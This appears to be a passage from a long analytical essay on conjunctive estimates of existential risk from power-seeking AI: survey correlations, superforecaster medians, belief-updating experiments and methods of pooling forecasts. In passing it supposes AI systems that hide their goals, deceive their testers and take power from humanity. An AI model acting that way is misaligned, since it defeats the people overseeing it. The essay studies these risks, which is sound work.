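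The critic who compared an optimist to a losing stock trader had already looked for such links in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), by calculating the correlations between the reviewers' answers. The critic first converted the answers to log-odds, which spread out probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive. If each were equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more would be positive only about 0.4% of the time.

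The critic told readers to put almost no trust in this calculation, which wrongly assumes that the 15 correlations are independent of each other. If there were two reviewers and one gave a higher number for every step, all 15 correlations would be positive, even though this would only show that one reviewer was gloomier than the other. The critic also admitted that they might not have included a result pointing the other way in the post.

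The correlations may also have been inflated by the way the critic handled Soares's answers. Soares had answered a three-step version, so the critic filled in the missing steps by splitting his two 95% answers evenly, one into two steps of about 97.5% and the other into three of about 98.3%. Giving one person uniformly high numbers tends to create positive correlations. But the pattern holds without Soares, since 12 of the 15 correlations among the nine reviewers in the table are positive when calculated with plain probabilities.

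Reviewers could also give an overall probability that differed from the product of their steps. Most of the nine stayed close to the product, but Kokotajlo gave 65%, well above the 43.5% his steps imply. The public table's summary of his objections includes worries about the multiple-stage fallacy. He also thought much of the optimism about AI depended on expecting warning shots, or was at least correlated with it. If he is right, anyone unsure whether warning shots will come has a shared reason to be unsure about several of the steps.

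### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events, about Carlsmith's steps. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) gives their answers. In the first round, the forecasters worked alone. In the second, others joined them, and the forecasters discussed the questions as a team and updated their numbers. The table shows the median answers from both rounds.

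| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems possible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
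| Product of the rows above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

After the discussion, the superforecasters' stated total was about five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. In the earlier round, the product was about three times the stated total. Even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent, the medians don't have to multiply to the stated total, because the median forecaster on one step may be far from the median on the next. The gap after the discussion therefore need not reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, and we can't learn much from either comparison about whether individuals conditioned properly.

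The individual forecasts from the first round are more informative. Twenty of the 21 superforecasters gave a number for every step. The product of their averages is 0.9% and the average of their products is 1.5%, a ratio of about 1.7, which is similar to the other two groups. But more than half of the 1.5% comes from one forecaster, who gave 100% both to alignment being much harder and to a trillion dollars of damage. Without that person, the two figures are almost identical, at 0.70% and 0.71%. The other superforecasters disagreed widely, but those who were pessimistic about one step were not consistently pessimistic about the rest. This is the best support in the survey data for treating the steps as separate.

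However, some of the superforecasters may not have conditioned their later answers on the earlier steps. One put both disempowerment and the total risk at 5%, although their six answers multiply to less than 0.01%. Another put both at 15%, with answers that multiply to 0.4%. They might have read the disempowerment question as asking how likely the whole chain of events was. If so, multiplying their answers counts the earlier steps more than once. Good Judgment had asked the forecasters to compare their multiplied totals with their direct estimates, and explained in its question that people might fail to condition on the earlier steps.

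The superforecasters also disagreed with Carlsmith in both directions. After their discussion, they gave higher probabilities than he did for the first three steps and much lower ones for the last three. They thought people were more likely to build dangerous systems, but that those systems were far less likely to take over. Someone split evenly between the two sets of numbers should put the risk at about 2.7%, but multiplying the averaged step probabilities gives about 2.1%. The error is modest because the disagreements about the early and late steps partly cancel out.

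Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat after seeing the results, but said the superforecasters' written arguments had not moved him much. He was less inclined to defer to them on the last step, whether permanently losing power to AI would be a catastrophe, because he regarded it as largely a question of ethics.

The superforecasters also answered a simpler pair of questions. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it arrives by then, loss of control over it leads to existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, compared with their 1% estimate for Carlsmith's argument. The extra 130 years could easily explain the difference, and the definitions also differ, so this is poor evidence that asking about fewer steps produces higher estimates.

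### Surveys about the whole risk

Other studies show how people's views of AI differ without asking for the probability of each step. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its project with sceptical and concerned participants in April and May 2023, after an earlier tournament had revealed large disagreements between experts and general forecasters. The participants looked for questions that could change their minds and whose answers would be known by 2030. According to the institute, one of the best questions would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the groups.

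If both camps expect roughly the same things to happen over the next few years, seeing those things happen gives little reason to favour either camp. Someone undecided between the two could therefore condition on an early step and rightly leave their estimates for later steps almost unchanged. Most of the adjustment would have to come at steps on which the camps disagree.

The groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics' median chance of severe harm from AI was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, though this covered more kinds of harm than existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also notes that some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale. One possible reason is that the sceptics expect everything to happen more slowly. With a deadline of 2070 or 2100, a belief in slow progress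 lowers the probability of several steps at once, because powerful systems are less likely to exist by then, and any that do will have less time to cause damage and take over.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who know least also worry least. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two camps in his results, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. These camps roughly match the optimistic and pessimistic worldviews in the earlier examples. But Field's results may partly reflect who chooses to study the subject, since, as Bates said of his own survey, people who already find AI worrying are more likely to put in the time to become experts.

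*The Economics of p(doom)* also contains scenarios with a probability for each step. Its authors made these up to fit the overall estimates of well-known researchers, so they can't show whether real people's answers are correlated. A larger recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 272 experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each of many risks would be over five years, under two scenarios. Their answers describe separate risks, not the successive steps of one catastrophe.

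### Disagreement between people and doubt within one person

The survey data show how views vary between people, but a conjunctive estimate usually reflects one person's uncertainty, which can be very different. Suppose all 42 of Bates's respondents had been like the undecided person in the earlier three-step example, and had answered with plain averages of 40%, 65% and 40%. Their answers wouldn't vary, so nobody could find a correlation in them, and scrambling would change nothing. Yet each respondent's product would be 10.4%, when their own beliefs imply 22%.

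A survey can therefore show little correlation between steps even if everyone who takes it makes the averaging error. The superforecasters' results can't rule out that error, and one person's estimate could be off by more than the factor of 1.8 in Bates's survey.

Correlation between people can also make the problem look bigger than it is. The commenter who proposed the direct test pointed out that shared optimism might be mostly a reasoning error, in which case scrambling the answers could improve the estimate. Suppose there are two steps, each with a true probability of 50%. Half the respondents are gloomy and say 70% for both steps, and the cheerful half say 30% for both. Keeping each person's answers together gives an average total of 29%. Multiplying the average answers gives 25%, which is correct, because the two groups' errors cancel out.

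But the same answers could come from people with rival theories of AI, one of which is right. If the true probabilities are either 70% for both steps or 30% for both, and we consider both equally likely, the correct total is 29%. We can't tell from the answers alone which situation we are in. Scrambling works if the truth lies near the average and people miss it in both directions. That is hard to assume for readers of a few websites about AI risk, whose errors might well all be in the same direction.

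Bates reports more direct evidence of doubt within one person. A few respondents told him that their views had two peaks, and that a single number couldn't express them accurately. For example, someone might think alignment will probably turn out to be either easy or nearly impossible. Bates's form accepted only one probability per step, so these people had to give a figure somewhere in between. To find out whether their steps were linked, a survey would have to ask for their answers to every step assuming alignment is easy, their answers assuming it is nearly impossible, and how likely they think each case is.

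## Whether people can update far enough on a step they only suppose

A survey like that would ask people to suppose something about AI and report what they would then believe. Every conjunctive estimate already depends on answers of this kind. Yudkowsky conjectured that these answers are wrong because people change their beliefs less when they suppose a surprise than when they see one. Economists and psychologists have tested parts of this conjecture, mostly with coloured balls and playing cards.

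### Supposing compared with seeing

*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) reports the most direct test. In it, 450 people in the UK saw two bags of blue and orange balls and were told how many of each colour were in each bag. A computer picked a bag by a virtual coin flip and drew a ball from it, and the participants estimated the probability that it had picked each bag. One group of 150 saw the ball's colour first. Another 150, before learning the colour, had to say what they would believe if the ball were, for instance, blue. The last 150 answered for both colours side by side. Everyone did ten rounds with different mixtures, for a bonus that depended on accuracy.

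The correct answer for a given colour is the same whether a person sees the ball or only supposes its colour. People who saw the ball missed the correct probability by 7.2 percentage points on average, but those who supposed a single colour missed it by about 4 points more. Answering for both colours added 2.4 points to the error.

People also tended to update too little. If a blue ball is nine times as likely to come from bag A as from bag B, seeing one should multiply the odds on bag A by 9. Aina and colleagues estimated what power of the correct multiplier people used. It was 0.76 for people who saw the ball and 0.63 for people who supposed one colour. Evidence worth 9 to 1 counted as about 5.3 to 1 when people saw it and 4 to 1 when they only supposed it. Yudkowsky was right that people update too little on a step they only suppose, but most of the shortfall was there even when the evidence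 was real.

Someone filling in Carlsmith's steps resembles the one-colour group, because they only consider what follows if each step happens. Considering both colours removed the extra error when the two were equally informative, but didn't help when one was more informative. With steps towards an AI catastrophe, one outcome is usually more informative than the other. In the earlier three-step example, alignment being much harder is seven times as likely in the pessimistic worldview as in the optimistic one, while the opposite finding is only three times as likely in the optimistic worldview.

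Reasoning ability and practice didn't protect people either. Supposing did about as much harm to those who scored well on a short reasoning test as to those who scored badly, and the one-colour group's errors grew slightly over the ten rounds. Before running the experiment, Aina and colleagues asked 38 academic economists to compare the group answering for both colours with the group that saw the ball. Fourteen expected the first group to be more accurate, 23 expected no difference, and only one expected it to be less accurate, as it was.

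Supposing did more harm when the evidence was stronger. Whether the colour was unlikely made no detectable difference to the harm, which counts a little against Yudkowsky's emphasis on surprise. But every colour had at least a 30% chance of coming up, so nobody in the experiment had to imagine anything very surprising.

### What this would do to a risk estimate

The table shows how much an error of this size would matter in three earlier examples if the forecaster shrank the evidence from every step as the participants did. The last example is the hypothetical person whose plain averages match Bentham's Bulldog's five figures.

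| Example | No conditioning at all | Conditioning as people did on a supposed ball | Conditioning as people did on a ball they saw | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps, equal weights | 10.4% | 19.2% | 20.5% | 22.3% |
| Five steps at 90% or 10%, equal weights | 3.1% | 25.1% | 27.1% | 29.5% |
| Five stages, 20% weight on the pessimistic worldview | 2.6% | 7.8% | 9.2% | 11.6% |

In the first two examples, conditioning as weakly as the one-colour group did lowers the total by only about 15%. The second step moves the forecaster most of the way towards the pessimistic worldview, and even weak updating gets them there after another step or two. In the third example, the total falls by a third, because the pessimistic worldview starts with a low weight and it takes more evidence to move the forecaster towards it.

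So the laboratory result can't by itself justify the claim that conjunctive estimates are several times too low. For errors that large, forecasters would have to come much closer than the participants did to not conditioning at all. They may do so, because their task is harder. The participants knew how many balls of each colour were in each bag and were told to update on a colour. A person assigning probabilities to a list of steps about AI gets no such prompt, has to come up with the odds, and may not notice that "alignment is much harder" is evidence about how governments will behave. The experiment measures how far people update when they know they should, not how often forecasters fail to notice that they should.

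### Strong evidence and weak evidence

People sometimes move their estimates too far. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, ran a similar experiment with 500 people and two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. Participants saw one card and estimated which deck it came from. They moved too little when the card's suit pointed to the right deck at least two-thirds of the time, and too far when it did so less than 60% of the time. They treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were.

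Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler's explanation is that people can easily tell which way evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they lean towards treating all evidence as moderately strong. The researchers also expect exceptions, for example when people can't tell which way the evidence points. In an earlier version of the paper, they predict that people will generally update their beliefs too little in that case. Carlsmith and Soares were in something like that position over whether serious early damage makes a later catastrophe more or less likely.

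A step that would surprise an optimist is like a card that gives strong evidence about which deck it came from. In the five-step example, each step has a 90% chance in one worldview and 10% in the other, which matches a card that points to the right deck 90% of the time. A 2023 version of the study fits a curve to the participants' answers, and on that curve evidence worth 9 to 1 counts as about 5 to 1. This is almost the same as the figure for people who saw the ball in the other experiment.

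Steps that both worldviews expect, such as strong incentives to build powerful AI, resemble weak cards. People may shift too much on these steps, which would make the later probabilities too high if the step favours pessimism. The effect is small, though. Treating evidence of 1.1 to 1 as twice as strong moves an even weight to about 55% instead of 52%.

On the same curve, people switch from moving too far to moving too little at about 64%, which corresponds to odds of 1.8 to 1. Each stage in the earlier model of Trump's nomination was equally informative, so someone who watched him pass one stage might update about correctly. The error would come in combining stages, as a list of steps requires, because four successes together are evidence of more than 10 to 1. In one treatment described in the 2023 version, people saw several cards and reacted too little to how many there were. Piccione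 and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, similarly argue that people fail to recognise two weak signs of a rare event as strong evidence when taken together.

The card and ball experiments both resemble a maths exam, so Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning at various points in an imaginary game. The fans had no odds to work from and had to judge how much a basket mattered. They reacted too much to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket says little about the result, and too little in the fourth. Experience and real money don't seem to remove the bias, since prices in a betting market covering about 260,000 sporting events followed the same pattern. So did prices of options on the American stock market over roughly 20 years, which moved too much when the outcome was months away but not in the last two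 weeks.

This evidence favours the critics of conjunctive estimates, but two other studies complicate it. In one of them, *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found that people given the same information updated too little when judging which hidden state of affairs was true, and too much when forecasting what would happen next. Forecasters working through a list like Carlsmith's make the second kind of judgement. They estimate the probability of serious damage if alignment is hard, but never the probability of a worldview. A forecaster might therefore update too little on an optimistic worldview and still raise the next number too much. This is a good reason to doubt that people always update too little when they state conditional probabilities, though the study doesn't compare supposed information with real information.

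The other complication is that people don't always overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) argue that people start from a guess based on experience and adjust it only partly, depending on which features of the situation they attend to. Neglecting one feature produces the usual pattern, but neglecting several can make people overreact to strong evidence too. The paper's experiments support this. A question about AI has far more features to neglect than a deck of cards, so the card results are an unreliable guide to the size of the error, and perhaps to its direction.

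### Forgetting that the worldview is uncertain

A forecaster may also fail to update because they have forgotten that their worldview could be wrong. *Real and Assumed Information* (Augenblick, Backus and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theory in which people faced with a hard question settle on one set of assumptions, reason correctly within it, and forget that other assumptions were possible.

Their example has two news sources, only one of which is reliable, and nobody knows which. Suppose that an event has a 50% chance of happening beforehand, that the reliable source is right 90% of the time, and that the other source's reports are random. The first source reports that the event will happen. Someone who keeps both possibilities in mind should average 90% and 50%, and say 70%. According to the theory, half the people will assume that the first source is reliable and say 90%, and the other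 half will assume that it isn't and say 50%, so their answers average to the correct 70% even though each person's answer is wrong.

In the five-step example, someone who assumes one worldview for the whole list will put the risk at either 59% or 0.001%. If half of a large group assumes each worldview, the group's average estimate is 29.5%, which is correct. This kind of forgetting makes people disagree wildly and feel too sure of themselves, but it doesn't make their estimates too low on average. The low totals come from people who use a half-and-half average for every step, or who drift from one worldview to the other partway down the list.

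The theory does explain how someone can suppose that a step happened without changing their later estimates at all. In the optimistic worldview of that example, each step has a 10% chance whatever happened before. A person who takes this worldview for granted, and then supposes that the first step happened, has no reason to change the 10% for the second. Their only mistake is taking the worldview for granted, and the instruction "suppose that the earlier steps happened" doesn't require them to reconsider it.

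The evidence for the theory is in a companion paper, *Assumptions, Disagreement, and Overprecision* (Little, Moore and colleagues, 2025). In its experiment, people looked at a scatterplot, made a prediction, and estimated how far off it might be. The plan for the experiment, *Preregistration for TAO-RRT Project* (2024), called for 600 participants, each predicting a company's future sales from 15 such plots. These predictions can be wrong because sales scatter around their trend and because the dots don't show exactly what the trend is. Some plots included the true trend line, so scatter was the only source of error. In the others, doubling the time to the predicted date quadrupled the variance from the uncertain trend but didn't change the variance from scatter.

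Someone who understood both sources of error would have given them equal weight, but participants' estimates responded more to the scatter than to uncertainty about the trend. Participants were also more overconfident, and disagreed more with each other, on the plots where the trend was less certain. *Model uncertainty and overprecision (TAO-RRT)* (Augenblick, 2024) reports that in a pilot study a year earlier, the gap between the two responses was 16 standard errors, too large to be plausibly explained by chance. Little and colleagues found the same pattern outside the laboratory. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects economists' predictions, the economists were too sure of themselves, particularly on questions where they disagreed most.

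A worldview plays the same role in an estimate of AI risk as the trend line does in an economic forecast. People in this field disagree enormously, and if the economists are any guide, most of them give too little thought to the chance that their own worldview is wrong, whether they put the risk at 77% or 0.12%.

People sometimes keep an old assumption even after seeing data that undercut it. Grass, Schirmer and Siemers (2025), in *Sticky Models*, had people study 40 past business projects to find out what predicted success. Some first saw a feature that seemed to matter, then a second feature that fully accounted for its apparent effect. Others saw the two features in the opposite order. By the end, everyone had the same data, but people who had started with the misleading feature still thought its effect was 2.6 percentage points larger than the others did, or about 50% larger. This gap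 appeared only among people who had spent relatively little time on the second stage, when the other feature was introduced. That is encouraging for a careful forecaster like Kaufman, who had worked at imagining what the earlier steps would imply.

### Overrated conjunctions

Older research suggests instead that people who guess an overall probability directly will guess too high. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble replaced before the next draw. Most preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on one red marble from a bag that was half red, even though the first bet has a 48% chance of winning and the second has 50%. These people seem to have started from 90% and not adjusted down far enough.

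The draws in that experiment were independent, so nobody had to condition on anything. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested a case with linked parts at a forecasting conference in 1982, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would follow. An invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension alone, but the typical estimate was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension. The invasion gave participants a reason for the suspension, which made the whole sequence easier to believe.

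These results give reason for caution about overall judgements of AI risk, many of which rest on a vivid story with a clear chain of causes. In Bates's survey, the tenfold gap between people's direct estimates and the product of their estimates for each step could also be explained by direct estimates that were too high. The survey can't separate this explanation from poor conditioning.

But people overrate conjunctions when they guess the overall probability, and someone who writes down the steps and multiplies their probabilities avoids this mistake. Bar-Hillel's participants would have reached 48% by multiplying. The finding therefore supports listing the steps, but it doesn't show that anyone's conditional probabilities are high enough. Bar-Hillel also found that people underrate events that can happen in several ways. They preferred the 50% bet to a 52% chance of drawing at least one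 red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. Someone guessing the overall chance that at least one of several safeguards works may underrate it in the same way, and so put the risk of catastrophe too high.

Research on whether breaking a question into parts improves accuracy is also only partly relevant. In 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong had 280 people estimate unfamiliar quantities either directly or by multiplying simpler ones. Breaking the question up helped when the answer was a very large number that people had little feel for, but otherwise it often made their estimates worse. This may give Carlsmith's method some support, since AI risk is also uncertain. However, the parts in these problems are quantities, such as a population and the amount each person buys. People can estimate the second quantity without supposing that the first turned out a certain way,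 and errors in different parts can cancel out. Errors from holding the wrong worldview all push in the same direction.

### A study that could settle the question

None of these experiments had people estimate the probability of a later event supposing an earlier one, then estimate it again once the earlier one had happened. Such a study would test Yudkowsky's conjecture on the kind of question that matters here. It would need many pairs of linked events that resolve within a year or two. For example, participants might estimate how likely a new AI model is to deceive its testers, and how likely its developer is to delay the release if the model deceives them and if it doesn't. They would also say how much they believe each of several worldviews. After the test results came out, the researchers would ask for the probability of a delay again.

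For any single pair, the second answer could reasonably differ from the first, because participants would also learn how the early step happened, as the people betting on Trump did. These details should sometimes raise the second answer and sometimes lower it, so if people suppose correctly, the second answers should on average equal the conditional probabilities they gave in advance, across many pairs where the early step happened. If the second answers are consistently closer to what the more pessimistic participants had expected, people did not update far enough when they only supposed the early step.

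Other news could distort the comparison by making everyone gloomier about AI between the two rounds. Researchers could avoid this by using results that exist but aren't public. A company could let them tell half the participants the result of an unpublished safety test and ask the other half to suppose it. Both halves would then predict the outcome of a second test, which the company already knows. The groups would differ only in whether the information was real, as in the experiment with the balls, but nobody would give them the odds. Researchers need the second outcome to check the predictions against, because people who are told a real result may still update too little, as the participants who saw the ball did. Matching their answers therefore wouldn't prove that a forecaster had updated far enough.

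A small study could test the most important claim. In the three-step example, a person who doesn't condition at all will say 65% for serious damage. Someone who conditions as well as the people who saw the ball will say about 81%, and someone who conditions like those who supposed one colour will say about 79%. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 25 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the 16-point gap between 65% and 81%. Detecting the 2-point gap between 79% and 81% would take about 1,500 people in each group, but an error that small would hardly change the total.

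A smaller version could use existing records. Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters have written down what they expect if powerful AI systems become possible and affordable. Once that has clearly happened, somebody could ask them about the later steps again. But the arrival of powerful AI is only weak evidence for one worldview over another, so evidence that alignment had turned out to be much harder than expected would make a better test.

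## Whether to average worldviews step by step or at the bottom line

Even people who condition perfectly have to decide how to combine forecasts that contradict each other. They can average the answers to each step and then multiply, or multiply each forecaster's answers and then average the products. They also have to choose which kind of average to use. These choices can matter far more than the errors people made in the experiments with balls and cards.

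A commenter challenged Bates with two imaginary forecasters, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives each of six steps a 10% chance, so her overall estimate is one in a million. Bjorn gives each step a 99% chance, so his overall estimate is about 94%. Someone who trusts them equally could report any of four figures.

| Method | Result | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean of the two totals | 47% | One of them is right about all six steps |
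| Ordinary mean for each step, then multiply | 2.6% | A separate coin flip decides who is right about each step |
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 21% | Both have some evidence about every step, and the steps are independent |
| Geometric mean of odds of the two totals | 0.4% | Both have some evidence about the catastrophe as a whole |

The 47% is simply half of Bjorn's 94%, because Aida's total adds almost nothing.

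We get 2.6% by averaging 10% and 99%, which gives 54.5% for each step, and multiplying the six averages together. As in the five-step example, most of the cases this covers are mixtures, in which Bjorn is right about some steps and the other person is right about the rest. But more than half of the 2.6% comes from the one case in 64 where Bjorn is right about all six.

Another way to combine the estimates is to take the geometric mean of their odds. Aida's 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and Bjorn's 99% is odds of 99 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 11, and the square root of 11 is about 3.3, so the combined odds are 3.3 to 1, or 77%. Six steps at 77% give 21%. This is higher than 2.6% because Bjorn's 99% is much further from even odds than Aida's 10%, so it affects the result more. If Aida had said 1%, the two would have cancelled out, leaving 50% for each step and 1.6% for all six. Combining their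 six-step totals instead, with odds of 1 to a million and 16 to 1, gives about 1 to 250, or 0.4%.

The commenter doubted that Aida and Bjorn's disagreements about the six steps were independent. If chance decided who was more pessimistic about each step, the same person would be more pessimistic about all six only one time in 32. A more likely explanation is that they have different pictures of the world. And if Bjorn turns out to be wrong about the first step, we should trust him less about the other five. The commenter still didn't fully endorse taking the ordinary mean of the totals.

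Bates replied that 0.4% better summarizes what Aida and Bjorn know, because the 47% hardly depends on what Aida thinks. He was right about the 47%. If Aida's total were 1%, ten thousand times higher, the ordinary mean would rise only from 47.1% to 47.6%, while the geometric mean would jump from 0.4% to 29%. But someone who thinks there is an even chance that Bjorn is right can't put the risk below 47%. Anyone who reports 0.4% must think there is less than a 1 in 200 chance that Bjorn is right, which is hard to reconcile with trusting him as much as Aida.

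### What the pooling rules preserve

Philosophers and statisticians call this problem opinion pooling. Linear pooling takes a weighted arithmetic mean of people's probabilities. Geometric pooling multiplies the probabilities people give to each outcome, takes a root, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

If we use linear pooling for every event, we have to use it for the catastrophe too, which gives 47%. The 2.6% comes from using linear pooling for each step and then assuming that the steps are independent.

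Aida and Bjorn both think the steps are independent, since each gives a step the same probability whatever happened before. The linear pool doesn't preserve this independence, because it gives the second step a 54.5% chance beforehand but 91% if the first step happens. The philosopher Robert Laddaga criticised linear pooling for this in 1977, and Elkin and Pettigrew set out the theorem behind his criticism in *Opinion Pooling*. If two people agree that two events are independent, their linear pool preserves that independence only if one person has all the weight, or if they give the same probability to at least one of the events. The covariance between two steps is zero under the same conditions.

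Elkin and Pettigrew consider this a serious failing. They cite an argument that a group whose pooling rule discards shared judgements of independence will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. However, a linear pool is itself a consistent set of probabilities, so a group that bets only at those probabilities cannot be certain to lose. To face a certain loss, the group would also have to accept some bets at other odds, such as odds that treat the steps as independent.

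A bent coin shows why it can be right to lose the independence that each view assumes. Suppose Aida thinks the coin lands heads 10% of the time and Bjorn thinks 99%. Each is sure how the coin is bent, so both treat the flips as independent. But you don't know which of them is right, so if the first flip lands heads, you should think heads is more likely on the next. If you treated the flips as independent, you would learn nothing about the coin from the first one.

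Christian Genest and Carl Wagner also argued against the requirement in 1987. They proved that when there are at least five possible outcomes, a large class of reasonable-looking rules can preserve every shared judgement of independence only by adopting one expert's view and ignoring everyone else's. The result applies to estimates with three or more yes-or-no steps, since three steps have eight possible outcomes and two have only four. Wagner later noted in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* (2011) that a rule can meet the weaker goal of preserving the independence of a list of variables chosen in advance.

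Geometric pooling can do this for Aida and Bjorn. Six steps that each happen or don't can turn out in 64 ways. If we pool the probabilities of all 64 outcomes geometrically, the six steps stay independent, and the chance that all of them happen is 21%. But if we pool only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 0.4%.

The answer changes because geometric pooling depends on how we divide the possibilities. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people both give a 50% chance of no rain. One thinks heavy rain is half as likely as light rain, and the other thinks it is twice as likely. If we pool only "rain" and "no rain", the chance of no rain stays at 50%, but if we pool heavy rain, light rain and no rain, it rises to about 51.5%. Geometric pooling lowers the probability of outcomes that people disagree about, and these two disagree about the kind of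 rain.

Aida and Bjorn disagree in a similar way about how humanity would avoid catastrophe. Aida expects most of the steps not to happen. Bjorn expects catastrophe, but thinks that if it is avoided, exactly one step will have failed to happen, which Aida thinks is extremely unlikely. If we list the ways of avoiding catastrophe separately, this disagreement lowers their pooled probability and raises the estimated risk. Dividing catastrophe into several kinds could lower the estimate instead. A forecaster who uses geometric pooling therefore has to defend a particular way of dividing up the future, and it is hard to see what would make one way correct.

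Geometric pooling has the advantage that, when everyone learns the same fact, they get the same result whether they update before or after pooling. With linear pooling, the order doesn't matter only if the weights change too. Elkin and Pettigrew suggest that the weights should change, and give the example of two equally expert racegoers who disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. When they learn that it did, the one who thought so has earned more trust.

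By the same reasoning, correct conditioning raises Bjorn's weight from 50% to 91% if the first step happens.

### Voting on premises and voting on conclusions

Courts face a similar choice. Suppose three judges must decide whether someone is liable for breaking a contract. The person is liable only if the contract was valid and they did something it prohibited. One judge accepts both claims, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that the person did something it prohibited. Two of the three judges accept each claim, so a vote on each claim would find the person liable. But only one judge thinks the person is liable, so a vote on the verdict would find them not liable.

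Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Voting on each claim resembles averaging each step of an AI risk estimate, and voting on the verdict resembles averaging the totals. If we treat each judge's votes as probabilities of 100% or 0%, each claim averages 67% and the product is 44%, but the verdict averages only 33%. Averaging step by step gives a higher answer here because two of the judges disagree in opposite directions about the two claims. Aida and Bjorn disagree in the same direction at every step, so averaging their estimates step by step gives a lower answer.

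The parallel isn't exact. Voting runs into trouble when people's opinions don't line up, but averaging can also go badly wrong when they do. Suppose one judge accepts both claims and the other two reject both. The paradox disappears, because the majority clears the person whether the judges vote on each claim or on the verdict. But multiplying the averages for the two claims gives 11%, while averaging the verdicts gives 33%.

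Voting on the claims lets the court explain its verdict and rely on different people for different questions. Someone estimating AI risk might want to ask machine learning researchers how hard alignment is, and political scientists how governments would respond to an accident. Averaging everyone's overall risk estimates gives weight to the researchers' amateur views about governments.

This is a good argument for asking specialists about separate steps, but it doesn't justify treating their answers as independent. The political scientists need to know what kind of accident they are being asked about, and in what kind of world. Governments may get little warning if alignment is hard because AI systems hide their goals, but the danger may be obvious to everyone if alignment is hard because safety work is slow and expensive. A forecaster can ask the political scientists about each of these worlds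 separately and average at the end.

### Considered opinions and rival models

Jaime Sevilla, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, uses the geometric mean of odds by default to combine the considered opinions of several forecasters, but recommends the ordinary mean for models whose assumptions can't all be true. For example, one model of when transformative AI will arrive might assume it will come from methods like those behind today's language models, while another assumes it will come from copying human brains.

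Some evidence supports Sevilla's default, the geometric mean of odds. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the ordinary mean. A critic suggested that the crowd had been too cautious and that the geometric mean did better only because it gives more extreme answers. Sevilla then pushed both averages towards 0% or 100% by whatever amount worked best for each. After that, their squared errors were the same, but the geometric mean still did slightly better on another measure that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

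These results are about single questions, so they can't show how to combine forecasts of linked steps. They are also less relevant to very unlikely events, where the choice of average matters most.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the ordinary mean of probabilities over the geometric mean of odds. In its example, one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and you don't know which to trust. The ordinary mean gives 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%.

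The philosopher Toby Ord gave a more striking example. Suppose one surveyor says there is a 50% chance that a holiday home will collapse tonight, and another says the chance is one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of the odds is about one in three million, which would make the house seem safe. The ordinary mean is 25%, which reflects the danger of sleeping there while the first surveyor might be right.

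Ord also showed that no formula can always be right if it uses only the forecasters' numbers. In one example, three players get one card each from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says there is a 50% chance that the third player will win. Neither can have the king, because a player holding it would have said 0%. So the third player is certain to win, although any ordinary average of the two forecasts is 50%.

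Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a similar case in medicine. A doctor is 97% confident about a dose and then learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. The doctor should probably become more confident, not less. When people reach the same conclusion from different evidence, the combined probability can be more extreme than either person's.

To apply Sevilla's advice to AI risk, we have to decide whether optimists and pessimists are more like rival models or forecasters with different evidence. The worldviews described earlier are rival models, because either training often gives AI systems hidden goals or it doesn't. So someone who is undecided between them and wants the total risk should use the ordinary mean.

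Real people are harder to classify. Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% each already include some chance that the other is right. Each may also know something the other doesn't, but they had read each other's arguments at length and still disagreed by a factor of fifteen, so missing information probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

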